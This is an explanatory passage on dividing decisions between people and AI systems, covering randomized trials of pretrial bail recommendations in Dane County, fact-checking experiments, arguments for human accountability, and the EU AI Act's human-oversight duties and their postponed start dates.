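Peng and colleagues suggest one safe arrangement, in which either the person or the AI makes the decisions and the other overrules only obvious mistakes. This requires people to be right whenever they feel certain. In the fact-checking experiment, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false.

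### Finding out which arrangement works best

The overlap models predict when advice, automation or neither will be best, but their thresholds depend on quantities that are hard to measure. An organisation can instead experiment by running the AI on every case, showing its advice in a random half of them, and recording the outcomes. Comparing the two halves shows whether advice helps, and the unseen recommendations show how the AI would have done alone. The organisation should also compare the results for different kinds of case, because the best arrangement may differ between them.

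It is harder to tell whether advice helps when the decision affects what anyone can observe. A judge who requires an arrested person to pay cash bail never finds out how that person would have behaved if released without it. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) show that randomizing whether the judge sees advice still reveals whether the advice changes the number of mistakes.

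For example, suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases without recommendations and 1,000 with them, assigned at random:

| | Without recommendations | With recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail, then committed a crime | 150 | 140 |
| Released without bail, committed no crime | 550 | 540 |
| Required to pay bail | 300 | 320 |

With recommendations, the judge releases 10 fewer people who go on to commit a crime and 10 fewer who do not. Because the assignment was random, the groups with and without recommendations contain about the same number of harmless people, so about 10 more of them must have had to pay bail unnecessarily when the judge saw recommendations. The total number of mistakes therefore stays about the same, although nobody knows what that number is.

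How well the AI would perform on its own is less certain. If it would have released someone the judge required to pay bail, nobody knows whether that would have been a mistake. The researchers therefore calculate the best and worst results the AI could have had. The range between them is narrow when the judge and the AI usually agree.

They applied the method to 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin, using interim data described in their 2024 preprint. The "AI" was the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring formula based on age and criminal history. Judges agreed with its recommendations about 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw them, but their error rate did not detectably change. The formula alone would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judges did. Llama 3, a language model given the same information, was also harsher than the judges. Giving recommendations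 only in cases where they seemed to help would have lowered the error rate by about one percentage point.

How well the formula compares with the judges also depends on the loss function. When the aim was to prevent missed court dates, the data clearly favoured the judges only if an unnecessary bail order was at least 1.63 times as bad as wrongly releasing someone without bail. When the aim was to prevent violent crime, the data favoured the judges even if an unnecessary order was only 0.35 times as bad.

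The method assumes that a recommendation in one case does not affect the judge's decisions in others. This may be wrong if judges learn what the formula tends to recommend and apply it when they cannot see its recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried to limit the problem by using only first arrests. An experiment that alternates between advice and no advice also cannot show whether people gradually lose skill. Testing that would require comparing people who have advice for months with people who do not.

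### Keeping a person in charge

Even if an experiment shows that the AI is more accurate alone, there may be good reasons to let a person decide. A patient harmed by a missed diagnosis can ask a doctor to explain it, and a court can hold the doctor responsible. Someone arrested can tell a judge about a new job or a sick child, which a scoring formula may not include.

The AI's average accuracy may also hide its failures. If one patient in 10,000 has a certain disease, an AI could miss every case without visibly lowering its score. A new scanner might also suddenly make the AI's probabilities wrong, and a radiologist might notice before the hospital had collected enough results to correct them. For reasons like these, some organisations may care more about whether AI improves a person's decisions than about whether the person improves the AI's.

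But these arguments do not require a person to make every decision. In the fact-checking experiment, people given the final say on every statement were right 72.3% of the time, which was less than the AI alone and 2.6 points less than the best division of cases. With GPT-5.6 Sol, giving people the final say is predicted to lower accuracy by 3.4 points compared with the AI alone. A radiologist who approves almost everything the AI recommends gives patients little protection but may take the blame for its mistakes. One who often overrules the AI but can't tell when it is wrong adds mistakes of her own.

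A hospital could instead let the AI decide routine cases, have radiologists check a random sample, and give patients a right to a review by a doctor with enough time and authority to change the result. This would preserve much of the accountability while sacrificing less accuracy. It would work less well for urgent decisions, or where patients could not tell that something had gone wrong.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, providers must supply these systems in a way that lets overseers understand the systems' abilities and limits and stay aware of the risk of automation bias.

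These duties do not apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment now in force postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment. For products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, they start in August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

The provision on automation bias mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance, so overseers may respond by following the AI less often in general. That would have made both the fact-checkers and the ChatBench workers who used GPT-4o less accurate.
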